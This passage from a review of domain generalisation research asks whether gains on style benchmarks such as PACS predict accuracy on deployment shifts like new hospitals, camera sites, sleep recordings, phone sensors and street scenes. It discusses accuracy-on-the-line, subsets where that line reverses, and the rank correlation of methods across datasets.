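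On DomainNet, Kempf and colleagues improved CLIP's effective robustness on clipart and sketches by training it on more domains. Ordinary classifiers also became more robust with more varied training domains, though CLIP was consistently ahead. This agrees with the exception that Taori and colleagues found, since the improvement came from more varied data.

None of these studies measured the relationship between source and target accuracy on NICO++, so any claim about it is an inference. When grass is the single source domain, every training image shows grass, so grass can't be a clue to the class. The target then has no link between grass and class to reverse, and target accuracy may well follow source accuracy. The multi-source version with class-specific domains should be a better test of reliance on unstable cues.

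#### Is PACS misspecified?

Whether PACS is misspecified depends on the cue. Ye and colleagues found that the shift in PACS is mainly diversity shift. Fur, for example, is missing from most sketches, so its strength is near zero when sketches are the target. By the condition above, a network that relies on shape should beat one that also relies on fur.

Training on edge maps raises accuracy on PACS sketches by 28 points (single-source, AlexNet pretrained on ImageNet), which supports this inference. It barely changes accuracy on ordinary photographs, so most of the gain must exceed what any reasonable line predicting target accuracy from source accuracy would give. Some of the gain probably comes from the resemblance between edge maps and sketches, but a method can clearly score higher on the benchmark for reasons other than better source accuracy.

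PACS has few cues that point to the wrong class in the target domain the way colour does in Colored MNIST, so a high score on PACS is weak evidence that a model can handle such reversals.

### Subsets where the line reverses

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues suspected that accuracy on the line partly results from averaging over very different target images. Their method, OODSelect, searches for a subset of the target on which networks with higher source accuracy do worse. They record which networks classify each image correctly and give every image a number $s_j$ between 0 and 1, where 1 means that it belongs to the subset. To find a subset of about $S$ images, they minimise

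$$\mathrm{corr}\big(\text{source accuracy},\ \text{accuracy on the subset}\big) + \lambda\Big(S - \sum_j s_j\Big)^2$$

over the numbers $s_j$, using transformed accuracies. They then calculate the correlation for a separate group of networks that played no part in the search. The table shows the largest subset for which it was about −0.3 or lower (2025, several source domains for the image datasets).

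| Dataset | Target images | Largest reversed subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (sketches) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |
| Terra Incognita (one camera location) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| VLCS (LabelMe photographs) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Civil Comments (text) | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |

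Any large test set probably contains some images that better networks get wrong more often, so the size of that subset matters more than its existence. For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over the whole target but −0.60 on more than three quarters of it. A hospital could therefore choose the network with the best average and get worse results for most of its patients.

The correlation was close to zero on the images that networks misclassified most often, so these subsets aren't simply the hardest images. On random subsets, it stayed strongly positive. The reversal persisted, though with a different strength, when the networks used to find the subsets and those used to check them came from different architecture families. Choosing the target images furthest from the source in CLIP's features often gave positive correlations, so an unusual appearance doesn't explain the reversal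 either.

The result for PACS is much weaker than for the medical data. The correlation reverses on only 250 sketches, although it is already close to zero (0.01) on a selected 60% of the sketches. It is unclear what the selected sketches have in common. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues used language and vision models to describe the selected images, and the descriptions for PACS included extreme close-ups and extreme weather. They acknowledge that the descriptions were not reliable, and extreme weather is implausible in plain sketches.

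Wrong or ambiguous labels could explain some of the PACS subset. If a sketch of a horse is labelled "dog", a better network is less likely to give the recorded answer, so it scores lower on that sketch. The near-zero correlation on the most misclassified images makes label problems less likely as a general explanation, but it doesn't rule out ambiguous sketches that weak networks often get "right". The subset has only 250 sketches, so someone could check them by eye.

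Label errors in the training data can also stop target accuracy from rising with source accuracy. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make the two negatively correlated, and proves a lower bound on target error for a linear classifier under such conditions. A network may have to use some irrelevant detail of an image to fit a wrong label, which could lower accuracy slightly on the source and much more on a target where that detail varies. This could affect Office-Home, which has both wrong labels and small training sets, but no one has measured it there.

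### Why accuracy on the line can still be useful

For a museum with drawings to sort, accuracy on the drawings matters more than effective robustness. If accuracy on sketches rises linearly with accuracy on photographs, a better network will probably help. But without results on sketches, nobody knows where the line is, so 95% on photographs could mean 74% or 40% on sketches. PACS provides those results for its own sketches and classes, so it measures something useful even if every method lies exactly on the line.

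A more general defence is that a correlation isn't spurious if it still holds on average in the target. If cows stand on grass nearly everywhere, a classifier should use the grass. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, who discuss this defence, reply that an average can conceal harm to particular groups, for example when a recommendation system relies on a link between occupation and gender. The defence works for a user who cares only about the total number of correct labels, but not for one who also needs good accuracy on unusual images, such as a cow on a beach. For that user, the benchmark has to report such images separately.

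*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) measures how often two networks give an image the same label, which requires no correct labels. On datasets where source and target accuracy had a strong linear relation, source and target agreement followed a line with almost the same slope and intercept as the accuracy line. A user with several trained networks and unlabelled target images can therefore fit the agreement line and use it to estimate target accuracy from source accuracy.

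Where accuracy had a weak linear relation, agreement did too, with an $R^2$ of 0.75 or less, so a weak relation for agreement is some warning that the method shouldn't be trusted. The 0.66 for PACS sketches would fall in that range. Unstable cues cause a worse problem, because networks that rely on the same misleading cue make the same mistakes. They then agree more often than they are right, which makes the estimate too optimistic. In *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023), experiments with spurious correlations gave moon-shaped curves instead of lines, and the curve for agreement lay above the one for accuracy.

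## Whether gains carry over to deployment shifts

A hospital needs a classifier that still works on tissue slides from another laboratory, and an ecologist needs one that works at a new camera site. A method that gains 20 points on PACS may help with both, or it may only be better at classifying the cartoons in PACS. Researchers have tested domain generalisation methods on tissue slides, sleep recordings, phone sensors and street scenes, but many of these tests train on several source domains, and the methods tested are often not the ones that lead on PACS.

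### What would count as transfer

Let $g_B(m)$ be the number of points by which method $m$ beats ERM on a benchmark, and $g_D(m)$ the same for a shift recorded in actual use, such as a move between hospitals. The least one could ask is that a gain on the benchmark goes with some gain in use:

$$g_B(m) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; g_D(m) > 0.$$

A stricter test is whether the methods keep their order. Rank $n$ methods on both datasets, and let $d_m$ be the difference between the two ranks of method $m$. Spearman's rank correlation is

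$$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum_m d_m^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

which is 1 if the order is the same, near 0 if the two rankings are unrelated, and −1 if the order reverses.

Someone choosing between methods needs their ranking to carry over to deployment. For deciding whether to use anything beyond ERM, it is enough that a method still beats ERM, though the size of the gain also matters because a gain of 0.1 points would pass this test. Neither test requires effective robustness, because a hospital also benefits from a method that classifies better everywhere.

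As with three target domains, three successes are weak evidence, because three methods that each had an even chance of beating ERM would all pass the looser test one time in eight.

### Hospitals in WILDS

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known collection of shifts from real applications. It has grown since its release. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) counts seven datasets in it, while *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) lists ten.

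Camelyon17, one of these datasets, consists of 96 by 96 pixel patches of tissue images from five hospitals. Each patch is labelled by whether its central 32 by 32 pixels contain any tumour. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, so the same kind of cell can differ in colour between hospitals. According to *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023), the WILDS training set has 302,436 patches from three hospitals. The fourth hospital provides the validation data and the fifth provides the final test data.

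ERM's results on Camelyon17 vary widely. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* re-evaluated one of the published baselines, a DenseNet-121 trained with ERM, and reported 81.4%, 88.7% and 63.1% on the three evaluation splits, a range of almost 26 points for a single network. Miller and colleagues found that networks with the same source accuracy can also score very differently on data from a new hospital.

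Koh and colleagues also tested two specialised methods, IRM and CORAL, with several source domains. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues report that neither method beat ERM on any of the original datasets, and that both were more than ten points worse on Camelyon17.

Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues compared ERM with seven specialised methods in a multi-source setting, using intensive-care records from four regions and chest X-rays from four sites. They found no consistent gain over ERM on the X-rays.

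They found small gains from the specialised methods on the intensive-care records, but only when they deliberately added a cue with a strong, misleading correlation to the label. They copied the correct label into the data as an extra feature and flipped it with a certain probability, much as in Colored MNIST. In one version, the flip probabilities were 0, 0.1 and 0.2 in the three training regions and 0.9 in the test region, so the cue was right at least 80% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in the test.

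These 2021 results provide little evidence about the augmentation methods that lead in single-source work, because Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues excluded methods that work only on images.

### Why iWildCam does not suit a single source

iWildCam contains photographs from camera traps, which take a picture when an animal passes. The task is to name the species at camera sites that were not in the training data. As *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) explains, the sites differ in camera angle, light, background and vegetation. This is close to what NICO++ imitates with its grass and water domains, except that nobody arranged the combinations.

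Papers report different sizes for iWildCam. *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* gives 186 species and 129,809 training images, while *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* gives 182 species and 204,888. The two papers probably used different releases, so results from different papers may not be comparable.

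Efthymiadis and colleagues rejected iWildCam for single-source testing because each camera records only a tiny fraction of the species. By the smaller camera count, 243 cameras supply the training images, or about 530 images each. Even if every species visited every camera equally often, each camera would have fewer than three images per species.

This puts a ceiling on accuracy. Let $C_S$ be the set of species in the source. A classifier trained only on the source never learns to answer with any other species, so

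$$A_T(h) \;\le\; \Pr_{(x,y)\sim P_T}\big(y \in C_S\big).$$

If 70% of the animals at the new site belong to species that the first camera never recorded, no method can score above 30%.

The usual score for iWildCam, *macro F1*, makes the ceiling even lower. For each species, it combines the share of its pictures that the classifier finds with the share of pictures given that label that really show it. The score is then averaged over species, so a rare species counts as much as a common one. A species that the classifier never names gets zero, so with ten of 186 species in the source, the score over the full list can't exceed 5.4%.

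Pooling all 243 cameras into one source would mostly remove the ceiling, but the network would then train on hundreds of backgrounds, and single-source training lacks that variety.

### Single-source methods on Camelyon17

Camelyon17 doesn't have this problem, because every hospital supplies both tumour and healthy tissue. Efthymiadis and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, trained it on pooled data from three hospitals without domain labels, and tested it on the other two. For ERM this is the same as ordinary multi-source training, so the test is easier than a real single-source one.

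The table compares their results with those of earlier methods. AugMix combines random augmentations and rewards consistent predictions, while AugMax looks for combinations that are hard for the network. AdvBNN trains a network with random weights on images altered to mislead it. ABA uses a network with random weights to generate difficult training images.

| Method | Hospital 4 | Hospital 5 | Average | Difference from ERM |
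|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugMax | 79.61 | 85.51 | 82.56 | −3.86 |
| AdvBNN | 87.30 | 80.79 | 84.04 | −2.38 |
| AugMix | 85.92 | 84.86 | 85.39 | −1.03 |
| ERM | 90.58 | 82.26 | 86.42 | 0 |
| RandConv | 90.64 | 84.75 | 87.70 | +1.28 |
| ABA | 91.85 | 87.92 | 89.88 | +3.46 |
| Edge maps in training only | 92.20 | 94.91 | 93.56 | +7.14 |
| Full edge-map method | 92.88 | 95.86 | 94.37 | +7.95 |

Three of the five earlier methods do worse than ERM on average, so augmentation does not guarantee a gain at a new hospital. The edge-map method is clearly ahead. Its fair score is 93.56% rather than 94.37%, because augmented validation selected the simpler version, which is the one a hospital without labelled target data would have used.

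Results differ greatly between the two hospitals, which can't be seen from the averages. AugMax is 11 points worse than ERM at hospital 4 but 3 points better at hospital 5, and AugMix is also worse at hospital 4 and better at hospital 5. At hospital 5, only AdvBNN falls below ERM. Even the full edge-map method gains just 2.3 points at hospital 4, compared with 13.6 at hospital 5. A different choice of hospitals could easily change which methods beat ERM.

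The ERM baseline score probably comes from an earlier paper, since Efthymiadis and colleagues don't mark it as a run of their own. Part of the seven-point gain from their edge-map networks could therefore also come from differences in training code and tuning rather than from the method.

Edge maps help with tissue, which is a little surprising because texture might matter more than outline there. Perhaps they help because they discard colour, which depends on the stain, and keep the outlines of cell nuclei. Comparing them with a colour augmentation, using the same backbone and tuning, would help test this.

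#### Do the methods keep their order?

Four of the methods also have published results on benchmarks with artificial or artistic shifts. All the PACS results use photographs as the source, and the digits results use MNIST.

| Method | PACS, ResNet-18 | Digits, LeNet | Camelyon17, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 38.9 | 52.0 | 86.4 |
| RandConv | not given | 74.6 | 87.7 |
| ABA | 59.0 | 76.7 | 89.9 |
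| Edge-map method | 65.5 | 82.6 | 94.4 |

The four methods rank in the same order on all three datasets. Their orders on digits and Camelyon17 would match by chance one time in 24.

But this is also the order in which the methods were published. Papers usually introduce a new method with a table in which it beats its predecessors on every dataset, so the agreement may reflect which results get published. The version of ABA also differs across the three datasets, so no single version is second best on all of them. This comparison satisfies the looser test for three methods but is only weak evidence that they meet the stricter one.

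The gains in percentage points are much smaller on Camelyon17, mainly because ERM already does well there. They carry over better when measured as a share of ERM's errors. The edge-map method removes 44% of those errors on PACS and 59% on Camelyon17, while ABA removes 33% on PACS and 25% on Camelyon17.

### From cartoons to kitchens and motors

*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, in which one team ran every method itself. The networks are multimodal, meaning that they receive several kinds of signal at once, such as video and sound. The team trained 7,402 networks on six datasets, tried the default settings and ten random ones for each method, and chose among them by source validation.

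One of the datasets, HAC, resembles PACS in that its domains differ mostly in visual style. It has videos of seven actions performed by humans, animals and cartoon figures. EPIC-Kitchens has videos from cameras worn by people in three kitchens. HUST has vibration and sound recordings of motors under four operating conditions, and the task is to diagnose faults. The domains in the sentiment task are three collections of video clips of people expressing opinions. The table gives average accuracy for multi-source training, with video and sound as the inputs for the two action datasets.

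| Method | HAC | EPIC-Kitchens | HUST | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOOSA | 70.95 | 63.76 | 78.23 | 66.60 |
| SimMMDG | 70.81 | 63.44 | 73.83 | 64.68 |
| MBCD | 70.17 | 64.87 | 69.14 | 62.34 |
| JAT | 69.75 | 62.98 | 70.88 | 66.14 |
| CMRF | 69.35 | 63.62 | 74.94 | 66.48 |
| ERM | 68.93 | 59.78 | 69.90 | 65.63 |
| RNA-Net | 68.75 | 59.37 | 70.23 | 65.89 |
| GMP | 68.72 | 62.63 | 77.47 | 62.35 |
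| NEL | 67.94 | 61.31 | 70.55 | 59.98 |

These results allow both tests for transfer, with HAC as the style benchmark. Of the five methods that beat ERM on HAC, all five also beat it on the kitchens, four on the motors and three on sentiment. The rank correlation with HAC is 0.75 for the kitchens, 0.22 for the motors and 0.48 for sentiment. With nine methods, a correlation has to reach about 0.70 to be significant at the 5% level, so only the correlation for the kitchens is significant.

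Dong and colleagues conclude that rankings fluctuate substantially between datasets. This holds for the motor data, where GMP moves from eighth place to second and MBCD drops from third to last. It holds less well for HAC and EPIC-Kitchens, where the rankings are fairly similar. But those two datasets share a task and the same pretrained networks, and earlier work in this area concentrated on action recognition. Methods developed on both datasets would tend to do well on both.

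RNA-Net, GMP and NEL did not beat ERM on HAC, but all three beat it on the motors, GMP by 7.6 points. A team that used HAC to screen out weak methods would have rejected GMP, the second-best method for its motors.

With a single source, the gains over ERM seem larger than "marginal", the word Dong and colleagues use for them. On EPIC-Kitchens, ERM trained in one kitchen averaged 51.25% in the other two. All eight specialised methods did better, and the best reached 57.00%. Networks trained on the target kitchens scored 71.05%, so the best method closed 29% of the gap between ERM and those networks. On the motors, however, training on a single operating condition could fail almost completely. For one pair of conditions, accuracy ranged from 1.75% to 18.14% depending on the method, although networks trained on the target condition make hardly any mistakes.

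#### A large pretrained model on both kinds of shift

The same benchmark includes results for CLIP with no training on the source domains. The largest CLIP model scored 91.1% on HAC, 20 points above the best specialised method and close to the 92.8% scored by networks trained on the target. On EPIC-Kitchens it scored 33.0%, compared with 59.8% for ERM.

The web has many cartoons and animals, but probably few videos of hands in a kitchen labelled with fine differences between actions. Someone who had chosen CLIP for its performance on the style shift would have got far worse results on the kitchen videos than with ordinary training. This is direct evidence for the earlier worry about leakage, since CLIP's high score on styles common on the web did not carry over to a less common kind of recording.

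### When image methods do harm

Lu, Hu and Chen (2026), in *SleepBand*, test single-source generalisation on clinical data, though not on images. Sleep laboratories record brain waves and eye movements, and label each 30-second stretch as waking or as one of four stages of sleep. The team trained on one of five public datasets at a time and tested on the other four. The datasets differ in patients, equipment and the share of time spent in each stage.

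The comparison includes three methods that a researcher might borrow from computer vision. MixStyle mixes the mean and variance of two examples' features. FACT mixes the strength of each frequency in two examples. CIRL encourages features that don't depend on irrelevant details.

| Method | Accuracy on the source dataset | Accuracy on the other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 83.12 | 67.62 |
| MixStyle | 83.46 | 64.99 |
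| FACT | 82.87 | 64.44 |
| CIRL | 83.17 | 63.05 |
| SleepBand | 84.04 | 72.25 |

All three borrowed methods lose between 2.6 and 4.6 points on new datasets, but their source accuracy is almost the same as ERM's, so a laboratory that validated only on its own recordings would not have noticed the loss.

Lu and colleagues suggest a plausible reason. Sleep stages differ in the strength of rhythms in narrow frequency bands, so mixing the frequencies of two recordings can remove the evidence for a label but leave the label unchanged. The same operation on a photograph of a dog changes the colours and contrast, but the dog is still easy to recognise. SleepBand is instead designed to use these rhythms. It passes the signal through narrow-band filters that it can adjust during training, and gains 4.6 points over ERM.

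The harm varies with the training data. MixStyle's loss comes mostly from the runs trained on SleepEDF, where it scores 52.6% against ERM's 61.8%. When trained on SHHS1, it beats ERM by about a point. FACT also beats ERM by 0.9 points in the multi-source version of the test. SleepBand is the team's own method, so they may have tuned the other methods less carefully. But poor tuning doesn't easily explain why target accuracy fell while source accuracy stayed the same.

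#### Smartphones

Phones can use motion sensors to recognise whether their owner is walking, sitting or climbing stairs. In *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, Napoli and Borin (2026) ran more than 410,000 experiments on this task, all multi-source. They tested shifts to another dataset, with different people, phones and recording procedures, and shifts where the same people carry the phone on another part of the body.

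They compared ERM with twelve other training objectives, most from computer vision. None was significantly better than ERM on new datasets, and none differed significantly from it on new body positions. ERM++, an improved version of ERM, had the largest gain on new datasets, at 0.8 points.

MixStyle lowered accuracy on new datasets by 1.9 points and the related method EFD-Mix lowered it by 3.4, but both tended to help when the phone changed position. Averaged over all the settings that Napoli and Borin tried, MixStyle changed accuracy by −1.3 points on new datasets and +0.6 on new positions, and EFD-Mix by −3.9 and +0.9. The task and the networks were the same in both cases, so the type of shift seems to determine whether these methods help. The size of the shift doesn't explain the difference in any simple way, because data from two body positions were on average easier to tell apart than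 data from two datasets.

Some combinations did help. ERM++ with DDG, which adjusts the network's filters to each input, gained 2.9 points on new datasets. But Napoli and Borin ranked 260 combinations by target accuracy, which makes the best one look better than it is. They also found that source validation captured only 53% of the gain available from oracle selection on new datasets and 26% on new positions, so users without target labels can't get the full benefit of these methods.

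### Paintings that help with street scenes

The strongest evidence for artistic styles comes from driving. In *Evaluation of Randomization through Style Transfer for Enhanced Domain Generalization*, Eisenhardt, Schaumlöffel and colleagues (2026) trained networks on a single source, street scenes from the video game Grand Theft Auto V, and tested them on three collections of real street photographs. The networks assign every pixel to one of 19 classes, such as road or car. Each class is scored by dividing the overlap between its predicted and true areas by the total area the two cover together. The mean of these scores over all classes is the mIoU.

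Training on the game images redrawn in the style of 10,000 paintings raised the mean score of a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet from 23.1% to 32.5%. Using several styles per image and adding some unaltered images and random colour changes raised it to 34.4%.

For comparison, they also took styles from real street photographs in the target datasets, which breaks the rules of domain generalisation. The paintings worked better. This is evidence against the suspicion that style augmentation helps only when it imitates the target, because oil paintings don't look like street photographs. Paintings probably vary more in colour and texture, and that variety may lead a network to rely on shape and layout.

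Simpler alterations can achieve much of the same effect. With a ResNet-50 and a different output network, simple changes to brightness and colour raised the score from 31.5% to 37.9%, and the full method raised it to 40.7%. The simple changes therefore produced about 70% of the gain without any paintings, but only 27% with a transformer.

The result shows that an augmentation from the same family as those that help on PACS can help with a shift that matters in practice. But the team tested its method only on street scenes, so the result doesn't show that a method's rank on PACS predicts its rank there.

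### What use adds to a change of appearance

Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença (2026), in *Generalization Under Scrutiny*, review methods for detecting objects in images from new domains. They describe the field's results as valid under the conditions of its benchmarks, which mostly pair one source with one target, keep the classes fixed and change appearance in a predictable way. They expect deployment to add rare classes, unknown classes, objects at other scales and rearranged backgrounds. Nearly all the methods they review train on target images, and they support their argument with no new experiment. But the argument applies at least as well to PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet, which have the same gaps, as the earlier table of shift types shows.

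**Class frequency.** Suppose a classifier finds 94% of tumour patches and correctly clears 94% of healthy ones. Its accuracy is 94% whatever the share $\pi$ of tumour patches. But the share of its alarms that are real is

$$\frac{0.94\,\pi}{0.94\,\pi + 0.06\,(1-\pi)},$$

which is 94% if half the patches contain tumour and 24% if only 2% do. With both rates at 86%, it would be 11%. A gain of eight points is therefore worth having at the lower frequency too, since it more than doubles the share of real alarms. But a pathologist who had read only the accuracy would not expect three false alarms out of four.

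**Sensors.** Dong and colleagues blurred the video in HAC, as a badly focused camera would, and accuracy fell by 8 to 13 points depending on the method. SimMMDG dropped from second place to seventh under corruption. When they removed the video and left only the sound, accuracy fell by 37 to 44 points. Without the sound it fell by at most 3.2. (The networks evidently rely on the video, so sound is no substitute when the camera fails.)

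The team also tested whether networks trained on HAC could flag kitchen videos as showing none of the known actions. On the unfamiliarity measure described earlier, where guessing gives 50%, ERM averaged 56.8% and MOOSA, the most accurate method on HAC, averaged 55.4%.

With humans and animals as the sources and cartoons as the target, all nine methods did worse than guessing at separating known actions from unknown ones. Scores ranged from 34% to 46%, and ERM scored highest. The methods usually rated cartoons of known actions as less familiar than real videos of unknown ones. The same mistake with images would be to reject a sketch of a dog, a known class, and accept a photograph of a lamp, an unknown one. A method can therefore become more accurate under a style shift while getting worse at detecting unknown classes.

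Time is the only added shift for which the evidence is fairly reassuring, at least for satellite images. Miller and colleagues found that accuracy on images from later years closely followed accuracy on images from earlier years. This may not hold in a hospital that changes its equipment or treatments.

### How far a style benchmark can be trusted

Defenders of style benchmarks can say that a sketch is a more severe change than any produced by a camera or a stain, so a method that copes with sketches has probably learned to ignore some irrelevant features of appearance. Their best evidence is the edge-map method, which improved results on PACS and on tissue from new hospitals, without tuning on the target. The street-scene results and the agreement between HAC and EPIC-Kitchens also support them.

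Sceptics reply that a gain is specific to a type of shift. They can point to the sleep recordings, where mixing styles made results worse, and to the phones, where the same method helped with one shift and hurt with another. Enomoto's style pseudo-domains also raised accuracy on PACS but lowered it on wildlife photographs.

Most of these results are compatible. Methods helped when they varied or removed features that have little to do with the label, such as colour in a stained slide or surface detail in a video game. Methods that altered the strength of a brain rhythm did harm, because that strength is the evidence for the label. So a user can ask in advance whether an expert could still label the altered example. Asking this would have given a reason to avoid FACT for sleep data, but it would not have predicted which of the two phone shifts MixStyle would help with.

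The sceptics have the better case that rankings do not carry over. A high rank on a style benchmark is weak evidence of a high rank on motor or sentiment data, and for single-source image methods the evidence on ranking consists of a few published scores obtained with different backbones. There is better evidence that some methods developed on style shifts also help in deployment, but for hospitals it comes largely from one method and one dataset with an uncertain baseline.

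A direct test would take few resources. Camelyon17 has data from five hospitals, which gives twenty ordered source-target pairs. Researchers could train the methods from the PACS tables on each hospital alone, using the same code and backbone for both datasets, and calculate the rank correlation between the methods' results on the two datasets.
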